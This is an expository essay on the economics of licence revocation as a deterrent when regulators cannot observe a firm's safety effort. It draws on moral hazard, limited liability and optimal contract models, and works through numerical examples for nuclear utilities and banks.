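# Can the threat of losing its licence make a firm take care that the regulator cannot observe?

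## Licences, revocation and safety effort nobody can check

Licence revocation is a public authority's permanent withdrawal of a firm's permission to carry on an activity. Governments license businesses and facilities such as banks, airlines, casinos, mines and nuclear power stations, and a regulator that can grant a licence can usually revoke it. It may do so after a firm causes serious harm. The threat of revocation may also change what firms do beforehand, since a firm with a valuable licence has a reason to prevent an accident that would lose it the licence. It is hard to tell whether that reason is strong enough to make the firm take care when the regulator can see accidents but not how hard the firm tried to avoid them.

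An electric utility that runs a nuclear power station under licence can train its operators well or badly and inspect its equipment often or seldom. Doing these things properly costs money every year. Skimping saves that money, and in most years nothing goes wrong, because serious accidents are rare even at a badly run plant. Outsiders therefore learn almost nothing about the utility's precautions from a year without an accident. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, a founding paper on injurers who cannot pay for the harm they do, uses such a utility as an illustration and gives training and inspections as examples of what it might neglect. Economists call the costly effort to prevent accidents "care", and they use "moral hazard" for the temptation to skimp on it when others cannot see it and bear much of the harm.

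### Ways to lose a licence, and reasons for taking it

The US *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, defines "license" broadly to include permits, certificates, charters and any "other form of permission". "Licensing" includes revoking, suspending or limiting a licence and attaching conditions to it. Revocation ends a licence permanently, suspension withdraws it temporarily, and non-renewal lets it lapse when its term ends. Non-renewal can harm the firm as much as revocation, but the regulator has to wait until then.

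According to its *Enforcement Actions*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suspends a certificate for a fixed number of days to discipline the violator and deter others. It suspends a certificate indefinitely until the holder shows that it meets the standards, and it revokes a certificate when it concludes that the holder is no longer qualified. Revocation may also deter, even though that is not its stated purpose, because a holder who expects to lose a certificate has a reason to avoid losing it.

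Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey for the New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, similarly distinguish deterrence, which changes conduct through fear of the penalty, from incapacitation, which prevents harm by removing the party from the position in which it can do harm. Besides prison, their examples of incapacitation are drivers who lose their licences and businesses that lose the right to operate in a market. A deterrent has to be larger when the chance of suffering it is smaller, but that chance is irrelevant to incapacitation, which depends on how much harm the party would do if it stayed. Shavell (2015), in *A Simple Model of Optimal Deterrence and Incapacitation*, concludes that deterring crime may need a high chance of punishment, and therefore expensive enforcement, while removing an offender does some good however low that chance was.

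Revocation can also let a regulator act on what it learns about a firm. Polinsky and Shavell note that an offender's record carries information about how dangerous that offender is, and the same holds for a firm. After an explosion, a regulator knows a little more about the operator it licensed and may revoke the licence for that reason. How to interpret the record of actual revocations therefore depends on whether their purpose is to deter carelessness or to remove dangerous firms. Closing a dangerous firm prevents harm even if no other firm takes more care as a result, and a threat that deterred very well would lead to few revocations.

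### Effort nobody sees and effort nobody can prove

A regulator may be unable to check a firm's care for either of two reasons. Care may be unobservable, as when no one outside the firm knows whether the night shift tested the valves. Or an inspector may have a fair idea that maintenance is careless but be unable to prove it in court. That inspector can still act where the law leaves room for judgment, for instance in deciding whether to renew the licence. If no one outside the firm can observe care, the penalty has to depend on an event that everyone can see, which for serious harm is the accident.

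In Shavell's 1986 paper, an insurer can verify at low cost that a firm has installed a safety device, and can set the premium accordingly. It will find it much harder to link the premium to behaviour, such as how well the firm trains its operators. Physical precautions are therefore easier to regulate than effort that leaves no object to inspect.

An accident can reveal safety effort that the regulator could not observe before, because investigators then read the maintenance logs and question the staff. Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, in *Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, cite the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005. In 2006 the chairman of the US Chemical Safety Board said that BP's global management had known of problems with maintenance and spending well before the explosion, and that the company had tolerated unacceptable deficiencies in preventative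 maintenance. Poggi and Strulovici (2020), in *Liability Design with Information Acquisition*, model this kind of discovery after harm. A firm decides how much to find out about a possibly dangerous product before launching it. The regulator sees none of that research unless the product does damage, and then sees how strong the firm's evidence was at launch. The penalty can therefore be lighter for a firm that had researched the product thoroughly.

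If the investigation finds no usable evidence, the regulator can only apply a rule that ignores conduct. Polinsky and Shavell's comparison of fault-based and strict liability applies directly here. Under fault-based liability, the authority must work out what the defendant should have done and whether it did so, whereas under strict liability it need only measure the harm. Revoking a licence after any serious accident is strict in this sense. The regulator needs to observe little, but a careful firm that has bad luck loses its licence too.

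When the regulator cannot observe care, it must also set larger penalties. Polinsky and Shavell compare penalties for a dangerous act, such as storing chemicals in a substandard tank, with penalties for the spill itself. A penalty for the act can be fairly small, because it need only match the expected harm, which is the harm multiplied by its probability. A penalty for the spill must match the full harm. When nobody can see the tank, the regulator can penalise only the spill, so it must rely on one rare penalty for all the deterrence it would otherwise have spread over many inspections. That penalty may easily exceed what the firm has.

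### Why damages and fines fall short

Limited liability is the rule that a firm's owners can lose no more than they put in, so damages beyond the firm's worth go unpaid. Shavell's 1986 paper examines how this affects care. An injurer with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as he would one of $30,000, because he loses $30,000 either way. Shavell also gives the example of a utility with assets of $100 million that might cause billions in losses.

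Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm. The socially optimal x minimises x + p(x)h. A risk-neutral injurer whose assets y are less than h minimises x + p(x)y instead, so he spends too little on care. The poorer he is, the less care he takes, and in the 1986 version an injurer with sufficiently low assets takes none. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1m of harm. His expected liability is $1,000, a tenth of the expected harm. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would reduce the expected harm by $1,000 but his expected liability by only $100.

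A footnote in the 2005 paper gives a reason why a poor firm might take more care than expected. If taking care means spending money, the firm is partly spending what it would have had to hand over after an accident. Care therefore costs the firm less than it appears to, and in theory the firm might even take too much. Shavell adds that the effect shrinks as accidents become less likely. It can be ignored for rare catastrophes.

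The usual remedies depend on someone being able to observe the firm's care. A negligence rule, under which an injurer who took proper care owes nothing, gives stronger incentives than strict liability and can work even when the firm could not pay the full damages, but a court must be able to tell whether the firm took proper care. Compulsory insurance makes the firm pay for the expected harm through its premiums, and it restores the right incentive if the insurer can observe care. If the insurer cannot, Shavell shows that a firm with full compulsory cover takes no care, because neither its premium nor its loss depends on what it does. In his example, a utility with a net worth of $200m and a $1bn policy might decline to pay for more frequent inspections. Without the policy, it would have some reason to pay for them, because it could lose its $200m.

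Fines are also limited by what the firm can pay. In Polinsky and Shavell's survey, the best fine for a given chance of imposing it equals the harm divided by that chance, so a firm with an even chance of escaping should pay twice the harm when it is caught. A fine raised in this way is more likely to exceed what the firm can pay. Poggi and Strulovici prove that, in their model, even setting every penalty at the most the firm can pay leaves firms doing too little research before launch if the ratio of the harm to the product's social benefit exceeds the ratio of the capped penalty to the firm's profit. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, counts the inability to pay and the chance that nobody sues among four considerations that decide between liability and direct regulation. Direct regulation is of limited use against the utility's failing, though, because the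 regulator can enforce a rule about training only as far as it can check the training.

### What a licence adds to the penalty

Shavell's 1986 list of remedies includes minimum assets, liability for parent companies and other related parties, and criminal punishment such as prison. Withdrawing a licence, which is not on the list, resembles prison in that both take away something beyond what the offender owns today. A firm with few assets that a court could seize may still hold a licence that entitles it to many years of good profits, and revocation takes those profits away.

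Licence value, written V, is the present value of the profits a firm expects if it keeps its licence, beyond what it could earn without the licence. A firm that could sell its plant at a good price, or carry on the same business abroad, would therefore lose less than its expected profits if its licence were revoked.

Treating the loss of V as a penalty on top of damages can also count the same money twice. If creditors and victims can already claim the firm's future earnings, because a bankruptcy court would sell the business as a going concern and give them the proceeds, then damages already take V and revocation adds nothing. Shavell's 2005 paper makes the parallel point that gains from a risky activity strengthen the ordinary incentive to take care if the injurer would still have them available to pay after an accident. Losing the licence is a further penalty only to the extent that fines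 and damages leave future profits untouched. This may happen because a statute caps the fine, or because the owners withdraw the profits each year and keep little in the firm.

### How much must be at stake

Suppose a firm considers skipping care for one year. It saves c, the yearly cost of care. In exchange it accepts a higher chance of losing its licence, and losing the licence costs it V. Care pays if

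(chance of losing the licence without care − chance with care) × V ≥ c,

where both chances are for one year. Now let λ be the yearly chance of a serious accident at a careful firm and λ + Δλ the chance at a careless one. If the regulator revokes after a serious accident with probability ρ, and never otherwise, the careless firm loses its licence with a yearly chance of (λ + Δλ) × ρ and the careful firm with a chance of λ × ρ. Subtracting one from the other removes λ, and the condition becomes

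Δλ × ρ × V ≥ c.

In an illustrative example, care costs a firm $100m a year and cuts its yearly chance of a serious accident from 3% to 1%, so Δλ is two percentage points. If an accident always leads to revocation, ρ is 1 and the licence must be worth at least $100m divided by 0.02, or $5bn, for care to be worth the expense to the firm.

At a discount rate of 10%, a firm that earns $550m a year after paying for care, and has a 1% chance each year of losing everything, is worth $5bn ($550m divided by 0.11, the sum of the two rates). If it gave up care for ever, it would earn $650m a year with a 3% chance each year of losing everything, and would still be worth $5bn ($650m divided by 0.13). At this threshold, the owners are indifferent between taking care and giving it up, whether for one year or for ever.

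Biais and colleagues derive the same condition from a more general model. An agent runs a hazardous business and can shirk without anyone else observing it. Shirking gives the agent a private benefit B and raises the rate of large losses from λ to λ + Δλ. Biais and colleagues prove that, for a business of unit size, the agent makes the effort if and only if each loss reduces the agent's future prospects by at least B/Δλ. Substituting c for B gives the $5bn again. The agent must also have at least that much to lose when the accident happens, because under limited liability no contract can take away more than the agent has.

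The same ratio determines whether care is worth having. Cutting the accident rate by two percentage points justifies spending $100m a year only if a serious accident does at least $5bn of harm. Suppose it does $20bn, and that the firm could pay $1bn in damages before going bankrupt. Care would then prevent $400m of expected harm a year, four times its cost, but would save the firm only $20m in expected damages, a fifth of its cost, so damages alone would not make the firm take care. If an accident also meant certain revocation, the threat of losing the licence would have to supply the remaining $80m of incentive. A licence worth $4bn to the firm, on top of what it would lose in damages, would be enough. The $5bn baseline assumes that the firm pays no damages and the licence provides all the incentive.

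People who disagree about revocation mostly disagree about the terms of this inequality. They may disagree about whether enough is at stake, which depends on V, and so on where the firm's future profits come from and whether they will last. They may also disagree about whether an accident reveals carelessness. The example firm, when careful, still has a serious accident once a century on average, and the regulator may be unable to tell it from an accident caused by carelessness. A third question is whether the regulator will act. Biais and colleagues assume that both sides can bind themselves in advance, whereas ρ is a guess about what officials will do later, when customers and employees depend on the firm. The inequality leaves out a fourth question, whether the threat distorts conduct. The example firm can only choose whether to take care, but a real firm that could lose $5bn because of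 what the regulator learns can also spend money on concealing it.

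## The case that revocation deters: a careful firm keeps its future profits

A regulator that relies on revocation does not have to inspect valves or judge how well a utility trains its operators. If it reliably withdraws the licence after a serious accident, and the licence is worth enough, the firm has a reason to find the cheapest ways of preventing accidents, including ways no inspector would have thought of. The threat can also deter firms that are too poor to be deterred by damages. It costs little to maintain, because careful firms have few accidents and the regulator rarely has to revoke a licence.

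### A large penalty in place of a large chance

Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), an early economic analysis of law enforcement, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. The number of offences then depends on the probability of conviction and the severity of the punishment. For an offender who is indifferent to risk, only the product of the two matters, so halving the probability and doubling the punishment leaves his conduct unchanged. Because catching and convicting offenders is expensive, Becker concludes that, against such offenders, society loses least when the probability of conviction is very low and the punishment very severe.

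The result depends on attitudes to risk. Offenders who dislike risk respond more to a harsher punishment than to an equal percentage rise in the chance of conviction, while offenders who like risk respond more to the chance of conviction. Becker cites estimates for seven American felonies in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. The owners of a big company are probably closer to being indifferent to risk than a burglar is, because they often hold shares in many other companies.

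For the example firm, carelessness adds two percentage points to the yearly chance of losing a licence worth $5bn, an expected loss of $100m a year. Adding half a percentage point to the chance of losing a licence worth $20bn gives the same expected loss. But Becker's authority chooses the size of the punishment, whereas a licensing regulator can take away only what the firm expects to earn. Becker notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high, and a regulator may likewise be unwilling to close a $20bn firm.

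### Profits that customers and employers can take away

A firm will behave well to keep its future profits only if those profits are valuable enough. Economists first worked out how valuable they must be in relationships with customers and employers. They used repeated games, in which the same parties deal with each other many times and can base how they treat each other on past conduct.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, consider a firm that promises a quality its customers cannot check before they buy. No court will enforce the promise. If the firm sells poor goods to one customer, all the others hear of it and never trust its promises again, and the firm cannot return to the industry under a new name.

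Klein and Leffler show that under perfect competition such a boycott does nothing to keep a firm honest. Competition pushes the price down to the average cost of good quality, so future sales earn the firm no more than it could earn elsewhere, and it gives up nothing by losing them. It will therefore take the one-off gain from selling bad goods at the price of good ones. Customers foresee this and pay only for quality they can check, so the better product disappears even if they would gladly have paid what it costs to make.

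Customers can prevent this cheating by paying more than cost. The premium, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money", gives the firm a continuing profit, and the firm keeps its promise as long as the present value of that profit exceeds the one-off gain from cheating. A higher price also makes cheating more lucrative, because the cheat collects the premium on everything it sells before customers find out, but it collects only once, while an honest firm collects every year. At an interest rate of 5%, a high enough premium will work unless a cheating firm can expand its output by more than 20 times what it would sell if it were honest.

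In this model, a price above cost attracts new firms, but their entry does not lower the price, because customers distrust a low one. Firms compete instead by spending on things that are worthless to anyone else, such as a logo or an expensive sign, until the premium gives only a normal return on that spending. A firm that cheats loses this investment. Machinery with a low resale value can serve the same purpose.

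*Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) models an employer who cannot watch his workers all the time and fires those he catches shirking. If a worker could find an equally good job the next day, he would lose nothing by being fired, so he would shirk. Each employer therefore tries to pay more than the going wage. When all of them do this, the general wage rises and they hire fewer people. A fired worker then faces a spell of unemployment, and this prospect deters shirking even though every job pays the same.

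### The regulator in the customer's place

If a nuclear power station releases radiation, most of the harm may fall on people who live nearby. The utility's customers have little reason to leave, because they get the same electricity whether or not it trains its operators well. Neighbours who buy nothing from it have no purchases to stop. The regulator can act for them by revoking the licence, which ends all the firm's sales at once, and it can refuse a licence to the same owners under another name. It judges the firm after an accident, much as Klein and Leffler's customers judge a product after buying it.

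An employer pays the wage premium himself, but a regulator can make the firm's customers pay it by limiting the number of licences, which lets licensed firms charge more. Scarcity also makes a lost licence hard to replace, just as unemployment makes a lost job hard to replace. If a firm could get another licence the following month, revocation would cost it very little. Klein and Leffler remark that government quality standards may need to be backed by a stream of profits, which the government could create by restricting entry or setting minimum prices. They also mention a bond that the firm would forfeit.

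A forfeitable bond of $5bn would give the example firm the same incentive as a licence worth $5bn. Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that workers may not be rich enough to post bonds, and that an employer who keeps forfeited bonds has a motive to accuse honest workers of shirking. A firm may also lack the money for a bond, which is the main reason to use the licence instead. A regulator has less motive to make false accusations, because accidents are public and closing a firm brings the regulator no money unless it can sell the licence to someone else.

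### How profitable a careful firm must be

The value of a licence depends partly on the firm's own conduct, because a careless firm expects to lose it sooner. Let π be the firm's yearly profit before it pays for care, and r the discount rate. A careful firm earns π − c a year and has a yearly chance λρ of losing V, since accidents sometimes happen to careful firms too. If the owners sold the firm for V and lent out the money, they would earn rV a year. The firm is worth V to them if keeping it yields the same amount after they allow for the expected loss:

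rV = (π − c) − λρV.

Collecting the terms in V gives

V = (π − c) / (r + λρ).

The risk of revocation therefore works like an addition to the discount rate. Care pays if Δλ × ρ × V ≥ c, so V must be at least c/(Δλρ). Substituting the expression for V gives

π − c ≥ c(r + λρ) / (Δλρ).

For the threat of revocation to make a firm take care, its licence must be valuable enough to outweigh what the firm would save by being careless. Each year the firm must earn the return on that value that its owners require, given that they might lose the licence.

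Shapiro and Stiglitz derive the same condition for workers. Their worker does not shirk if the wage is at least rVᵤ + (r + b + q)e/q, where Vᵤ is the value of being unemployed, b the chance of leaving the job for unrelated reasons, q the chance that the employer catches a shirker, and e the cost of effort. For the firm, Vᵤ is zero, because V already excludes whatever the firm could earn without its licence. Substituting π for the wage, c for e, λρ for b and Δλρ for q then gives the formula above.

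If every accident leads to revocation, the formula gives the same results for the example firm as before, with V at $5bn and earnings at $550m a year. If only one accident in four leads to revocation, V must be $20bn. The firm must then earn 10.25% of V each year (the 10% discount rate plus a quarter of the 1% accident rate), or $2.05bn.

| Chance of revocation after an accident (ρ) | Licence value needed (V) | Yearly profit needed after paying for care (π − c) |
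|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5bn | $550m |
| 0.5 | $10bn | $1.05bn |
| 0.25 | $20bn | $2.05bn |
| 0.1 | $50bn | $5.05bn |

The profit in the last column is $50m + $500m/ρ. The $50m covers the risk that a careful firm has an accident anyway, and even an infinitely patient firm would need it. The firm needs the additional $500m/ρ because skipping care saves money now and the firm loses its profits only later.

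A stricter regulator also makes the licence slightly less valuable. Suppose a careful firm earns $550m a year. Raising ρ from 0.25 to 1 (certain revocation) lowers the value of its licence by 7%, from about $5.4bn to $5bn. But the same change makes the threat to a careless firm, ΔλρV, nearly four times as strong, raising it from about $27m a year to $100m.

If competition held prices down to cost, π − c would be zero. The licence would then be worth nothing, and the threat of losing it could not make the firm take care, even if revocation were certain. Revocation can deter only if the firm's price is above the competitive level, which just covers the costs the firm could avoid or recover by leaving the business.

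Such profits need not make the project unusually attractive to investors. Suppose the firm had to spend $5bn on a plant that has no other use, and its owners require a return of 10%, plus 1% for the risk of losing everything despite taking care. Earning $550m a year, or 11%, would just meet that requirement. But once the plant exists, its owners have $5bn to lose if the firm loses its licence, less whatever another licensed operator would pay for the plant.

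The regulator can also put more at stake by treating several licences as one. Klein and Leffler note that a company with many products needs a smaller premium on each if customers who receive one bad product stop buying the others too. Similarly, if a firm had ten plants like the one in the example, and the regulator closed all ten after an accident at any of them, each plant would need to earn only $100m a year after paying for care, instead of $550m. The rule is harsh, because even a careful firm with ten plants has a serious accident once a decade on average and would then lose all ten licences.

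### Protecting profits or encouraging competition

A government that wants cheap electricity will license more generators and let them compete, which makes every existing licence worth less. If lower prices cut the example firm's $550m profit by a fifth, the licence is worth $4bn and the threat of losing it comes to $80m a year, which is less than care costs. Restricting entry keeps the licence valuable, but customers pay higher prices. Incumbents can also cite safety as a reason to keep out rivals, whether or not they take care themselves.

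Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, worked through this dilemma for banks in 2000. In their model a bank takes deposits and invests them either prudently or in a gamble that pays more if it succeeds but less on average. Deposit insurance covers the depositors, so they do not care which the bank chooses. The regulator cannot see the choice either, but it inspects the balance sheet at the end of each period and revokes the franchise of any bank that cannot repay its depositors. The bank invests prudently if

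π_G − π_P ≤ (1 − θ)δV_P,

where π_G and π_P are this period's expected profits from gambling and from prudence, θ is the chance that the gamble succeeds, δ is what a dollar next period is worth today, and V_P is the value of a bank that is always prudent. The left side is the immediate gain from gambling, and the right side is the chance of failure multiplied by the future profits that failure would destroy. This is the licence condition again, except that a prudent bank in this model never fails.

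The condition is sensitive to competition. In an illustrative example, prudent loans return 8%, while a gamble has an even chance of returning 12% and otherwise ruins the bank. A dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. If the bank pays depositors 7.6%, it earns $0.40 a year on each $100 of deposits by being prudent and an average of $2.20 by gambling. The extra $1.80 equals the expected cost of an even chance of losing future profits worth $3.60, so the bank is indifferent between the two. If competition for deposits raises the rate to 7.8%, the prudent profit halves, and so does the value of future profits. Gambling now gains the bank $1.90 at an expected cost of $0.90, so it gambles.

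The usual remedy is a capital requirement, which makes the owners invest more of their own money, so they lose more when a gamble fails. But that money could earn more elsewhere than it does in prudent loans, so a higher requirement also lowers the bank's yearly profits and the value of its franchise. Hellmann and colleagues show that for sufficiently patient banks this second effect is stronger, and a higher requirement makes gambling more attractive.

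Hellmann and colleagues propose adding a ceiling on the interest rate that banks may pay depositors, which directly raises the profits of prudent banks. They prove that for any policy based on capital requirements alone, some combination with a ceiling makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A ceiling helps because a bank that plans to gamble earns more this year on each deposit than a prudent bank does, so it offers higher rates to take deposits from its rivals. A ceiling slightly above the rate that prudent banks pay would prevent this without affecting those banks. The proof treats the cost of capital and the return on loans as fixed. When they let both vary, they still find ceilings useful but drop the claim that nobody loses, since borrowers might.

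The United States had mixed results with such ceilings under a rule called Regulation Q. In the 1960s and 1970s, banks that could not compete on interest competed through free toasters, advertising and new branches, and so spent part of the profits the rule protected. After the 1973 oil shock, inflation exceeded the ceiling, which encouraged savers to move their money elsewhere. Hellmann and colleagues suggest setting the ceiling at a fixed margin above the yield on government debt, so that it would rise with inflation.

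Limiting the number of banks would also raise the value of each franchise, but Hellmann and colleagues regard it as less efficient than a ceiling because it would not stop a bank from bidding for its rivals' deposits. If anyone may enter, the government can charge a licence fee. Banks then enter only while the franchise is worth at least as much as the fee and their other sunk costs. The fee partly resolves the dilemma. Customers still pay high prices, but some of the profit goes to the public, and the bank has just as much to lose because it has already paid the fee.

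### Managers, closing dates and races

The formula assumes that whoever decides about care expects to share in the firm's profits for as long as the licence lasts, but many managers do not. Suppose a manager receives a fixed share of each year's profit and has a 20% chance each year of leaving. He then discounts the firm's future profits at 30% instead of 10%. At that rate, he treats a licence that earns $550m a year as worth about $1.8bn. Skipping care saves $100m and adds an expected loss of only about $35m, so he skips it. The firm would have to earn $1.55bn a year for him to take care.

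Paying a manager in shares that he must keep gives him more reason to take care, because an accident this year also destroys the part of the share price that comes from profits expected after he leaves. This does not help if his neglect causes an accident only after he has sold the shares. Hellmann and colleagues mention a worse case, in which managers extract money from a bank even though this makes it insolvent. The value of the bank's franchise does not restrain these managers at all.

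A firm that is about to leave the business has little future profit to protect. Klein and Leffler find that their mechanism fails from the first period if the closing date is known in advance. The firm will cheat in the last period because it has no later sales to lose. Customers expect this and refuse to pay the premium, so the firm has nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first sale. The mechanism can survive if nobody knows which period will be the last.

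The threat of revocation weakens more gradually, because people keep paying for electricity whether or not they expect the operators to be careful. If the threat were certain to be carried out, an example firm that earns exactly $550m a year would stop taking care as soon as its owners learned of any closing date. One that earns $2.05bn a year would take care until a little under three years before closing. An owner who plans to sell the business as a going concern has a reason to take care until the sale, since the buyer is paying for the licence.

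Revocation deters less well in a race, because skimping on care saves c and can also put a firm ahead of its rivals. Suppose a year of skimping gives the example firm a lead that makes its licence worth $1bn more. The firm saves $100m and has a 97% chance of keeping its licence and the extra $1bn, so its expected gain is $1.07bn. If an accident always leads to revocation and skimping raises the risk of an accident by two percentage points, the original licence would have to be worth $53.5bn, instead of $5bn, to outweigh that gain. If the lead instead adds a fixed percentage to V, and that percentage is more than about 2%, no licence value is high enough to make the firm take care.

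Banks that outbid each other for deposits are in such a race. Hellmann and colleagues suggest "speed limits" on growth, which would make gambling less profitable but would also hold back banks that deserve to grow because they have better investments or lower costs. Klein and Leffler similarly think customers are unlikely to rely on the threat of lost future sales to deter cheating when a cheating firm can greatly expand its output at little extra cost.

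Defenders of the threat can reply that fast-growing firms have more to lose. Klein and Leffler note that a firm needs a smaller premium to keep it honest if its customers expect demand for its product to grow. The licence formula subtracts the growth rate from the discount rate. If the example firm's profits and its cost of care both grow by 5% a year, it needs to earn only $300m in the first year, instead of $550m, for its licence to be worth $5bn. A young firm can therefore hold a very valuable licence even while it makes modest profits or losses.

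That reply works for growth that the firm would enjoy even if it took care. If the firm already earns $550m a year, growth of 5% makes the licence worth about $9.2bn and the threat of losing it about $183m in the first year, well above the cost of care. But if a year of skimping on care would raise the licence's value by even 1%, the firm would still gain by skimping.

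## The objection that an accident says little about care

A utility that trains its operators well and inspects every valve on time can still have an explosion, and one that neglects both for decades can retire its plant undamaged. The example firm has a 1% yearly chance of a serious accident if it takes care and a 3% chance if it does not. Over ten years, a regulator that revokes the licence after every serious accident would therefore close about 10% of careful firms like this one and leave about 74% of careless ones open.

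In an industry of 100 such firms, 90 of which take care, the careful firms together have an average of 0.9 accidents a year and the careless firms 0.3. Three in four revocations therefore fall on careful firms. That share rises as the threat leads more firms to take care, and reaches 100% if they all do.

Careless firms that avoid accidents weaken the case for revocation less than careful firms that have them. A firm decides how much care to take before it knows whether it will have an accident, and a careless firm that goes ten years without one still runs an extra risk of losing its licence every year. Deterrence depends on the size of that extra risk, and therefore on Δλ.

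Skipping care may raise the chance of an accident by less than two percentage points. Suppose it raises the yearly chance only from 1% to 1.1%. If the regulator always revokes the licence after an accident, the licence must be worth $100m divided by 0.001, or $100bn, for the firm to take care. At a discount rate of 10%, and with a 1% chance each year of losing everything, the firm would have to earn $11bn a year after paying for care, 20 times as much as before. Such care is worth its cost to society only if an accident does at least $100bn of harm. The objection therefore matters most for catastrophes, where a small cut in risk can justify a large expense and few firms have as much to lose as their victims.

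Δλ can be this small even when an accident is strong evidence of carelessness. If care cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 0.11% to 0.01%, a careless firm is 11 times as likely to have one as a careful firm. Few careful firms will lose their licences through bad luck, but accidents are so rare that the licence must still be worth $100bn for the threat to work.

### Penalties short of closure

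The basic condition assumes that the regulator either revokes the licence or does nothing. Biais and colleagues allow milder penalties and find the best combination. In their model, a principal sets the terms for an agent who runs the business. The principal may be a financier, an insurer or society at large, and bears the cost of accidents because the agent starts with no money. Both are indifferent to risk, but the agent is more impatient. The business can shrink at once but grow only slowly, and its profits, the harm it does and the agent's benefit from shirking are all proportional to its size.

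Losses follow a Poisson process, which means that the chance of a loss in any short interval is the current accident rate multiplied by the length of the interval, whatever happened before. A clean decade does not make the next day any safer, and the agent decides about effort afresh at every moment. Over a short time dt, shirking brings the agent B × dt for each unit of size and raises the chance of a loss by Δλ × dt. If a loss reduces the agent's expected future payoff by H per unit of size, shirking has an expected cost of Δλ × H × dt. The interval cancels, and the agent makes the effort if

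H ≥ B/Δλ.

Replacing B with c and H with ρV gives the licence condition. But H can take other forms, and a firm with a very valuable licence can lose H without losing the licence.

Under the best contract, the principal tracks how much the agent can expect to receive in future for each unit of size. This figure rises while nothing goes wrong and falls by B/Δλ at each loss. A smaller cut would not induce effort, and a larger one would bring the agent needlessly close to having too little left to lose, at which point the principal has to shrink a profitable business. After a loss, the agent receives no payments until the figure is high enough again. Expansion also has to wait until the figure is high enough, though it resumes before payments do.

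For the example firm, B/Δλ is $5bn, so at full size an accident must cost the owners $5bn to deter carelessness. If they expect payments worth $20bn, an accident reduces that to $15bn, and the principal can impose the loss by suspending payments while the firm continues at full size. If they expect only $8bn, an accident leaves them with $3bn, which is less than the $5bn they would have to lose in the next one. The principal therefore shrinks the firm to three-fifths of its size, so that skipping care saves only $60m a year and the threat of losing $3bn is just enough to deter it. Of the owners' $5bn loss, $3.2bn comes from closing two-fifths of the business and $1.8bn from suspended payments on the rest.

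A second accident the next day would close the rest. At the example's rates, the firm would have to avoid accidents for about six and a half years before it could have one without shrinking.

A regulator could imitate parts of this contract by withdrawing permission for some of a firm's plants, or by making the firm pay its profits into a fund that it would forfeit after another accident. If the licence is worth $20bn and the regulator can only close plants, closing a quarter of the capacity after each accident takes away the required $5bn. A one-in-four chance of losing the whole licence would deter equally well. Biais and colleagues note that closing the business at random would be worth as much to the principal as downsizing, but harder to put into practice.

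Revoking the whole $20bn licence after every accident would impose four times the penalty needed for deterrence. A careful firm would expect to lose $200m a year instead of $50m, and if it had an accident, its customers would lose a careful supplier. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, an employer can fire every worker he catches shirking because he never mistakes a diligent worker for a shirker. Closing a firm after every accident would punish some careful firms too, because care makes accidents rarer but does not eliminate them.

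The waste from revocation depends partly on assuming that no one else has the agent's skills and that the assets are worthless once the business closes. If another operator could take over a power station the next morning, revocation would waste much less. Full closure can also be unavoidable. If a firm has only $5bn to lose, the downsizing rule closes the whole business after an accident, as automatic revocation would.

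Careful firms suffer for bad luck even under the best contract. Biais and colleagues prove that a firm with little capacity to grow will eventually shrink to nothing, even if it always takes care. But a firm that can expand cheaply and quickly enough will outgrow its losses. At the example's rates, growth of a little under 0.1% a year would be enough.

*Accident Risk, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2008), an earlier version of the model, shows how insurance could serve the same purpose. The firm keeps cash reserves and pays the first B/Δλ of each loss from them, while the insurer pays the rest. If an accident did $20bn of harm, the example firm would pay $5bn and the insurer $15bn. The insurer would also require the firm to shrink if its reserves fell too low. The firm therefore still has a reason to take care, which full cover would remove.

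The assumption that both sides can bind themselves in advance is strong. Under the best contract the firm always takes care, so the principal knows that each accident was bad luck and that shrinking the firm will give up gains the two could have shared. The principal must shrink it anyway, because a firm that expected forgiveness would have no reason to take care. Regulators may find it hard not to forgive, which is a separate objection.

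### Which evidence to use

An accident can be useful evidence for setting a penalty even when everyone knows that the firm took care. Its usefulness depends on how much more likely the accident would be if the firm did not. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) gives a general test of which evidence an employer should use when he cannot see an employee's effort. The employee dislikes risk, so the employer has to compensate him if his pay depends on luck. In a result known as the informativeness principle, Holmström shows that it is worth basing pay on an additional signal if and only if the signal adds information about effort to what the existing measures provide.

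Let x be the result the employer already observes, y the additional signal and a the employee's effort. The signal is worthless if the joint probability density of x and y has the form g(x, y) × h(x, a), because effort then affects only the factor that does not contain y. If the signal does carry information, pay should depend on how much more or less likely effort makes each combination of x and y. For the example firm, a serious accident is three times as likely without care as with it, but a year without an accident is 0.98 times as likely, so a clean year deserves almost no credit.

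Suppose care affects whether a chemical tank bursts but not which way the wind blows afterwards. Once the tank has burst, the number of casualties depends on the wind, so it is no further evidence about care. A regulator interested only in incentives should therefore treat a burst that hurts nobody like one that kills twenty people. If ten tanks burst for every one that causes a disaster, acting on every burst also multiplies Δλ by ten, which reduces the licence value needed for deterrence from $100bn to $10bn.

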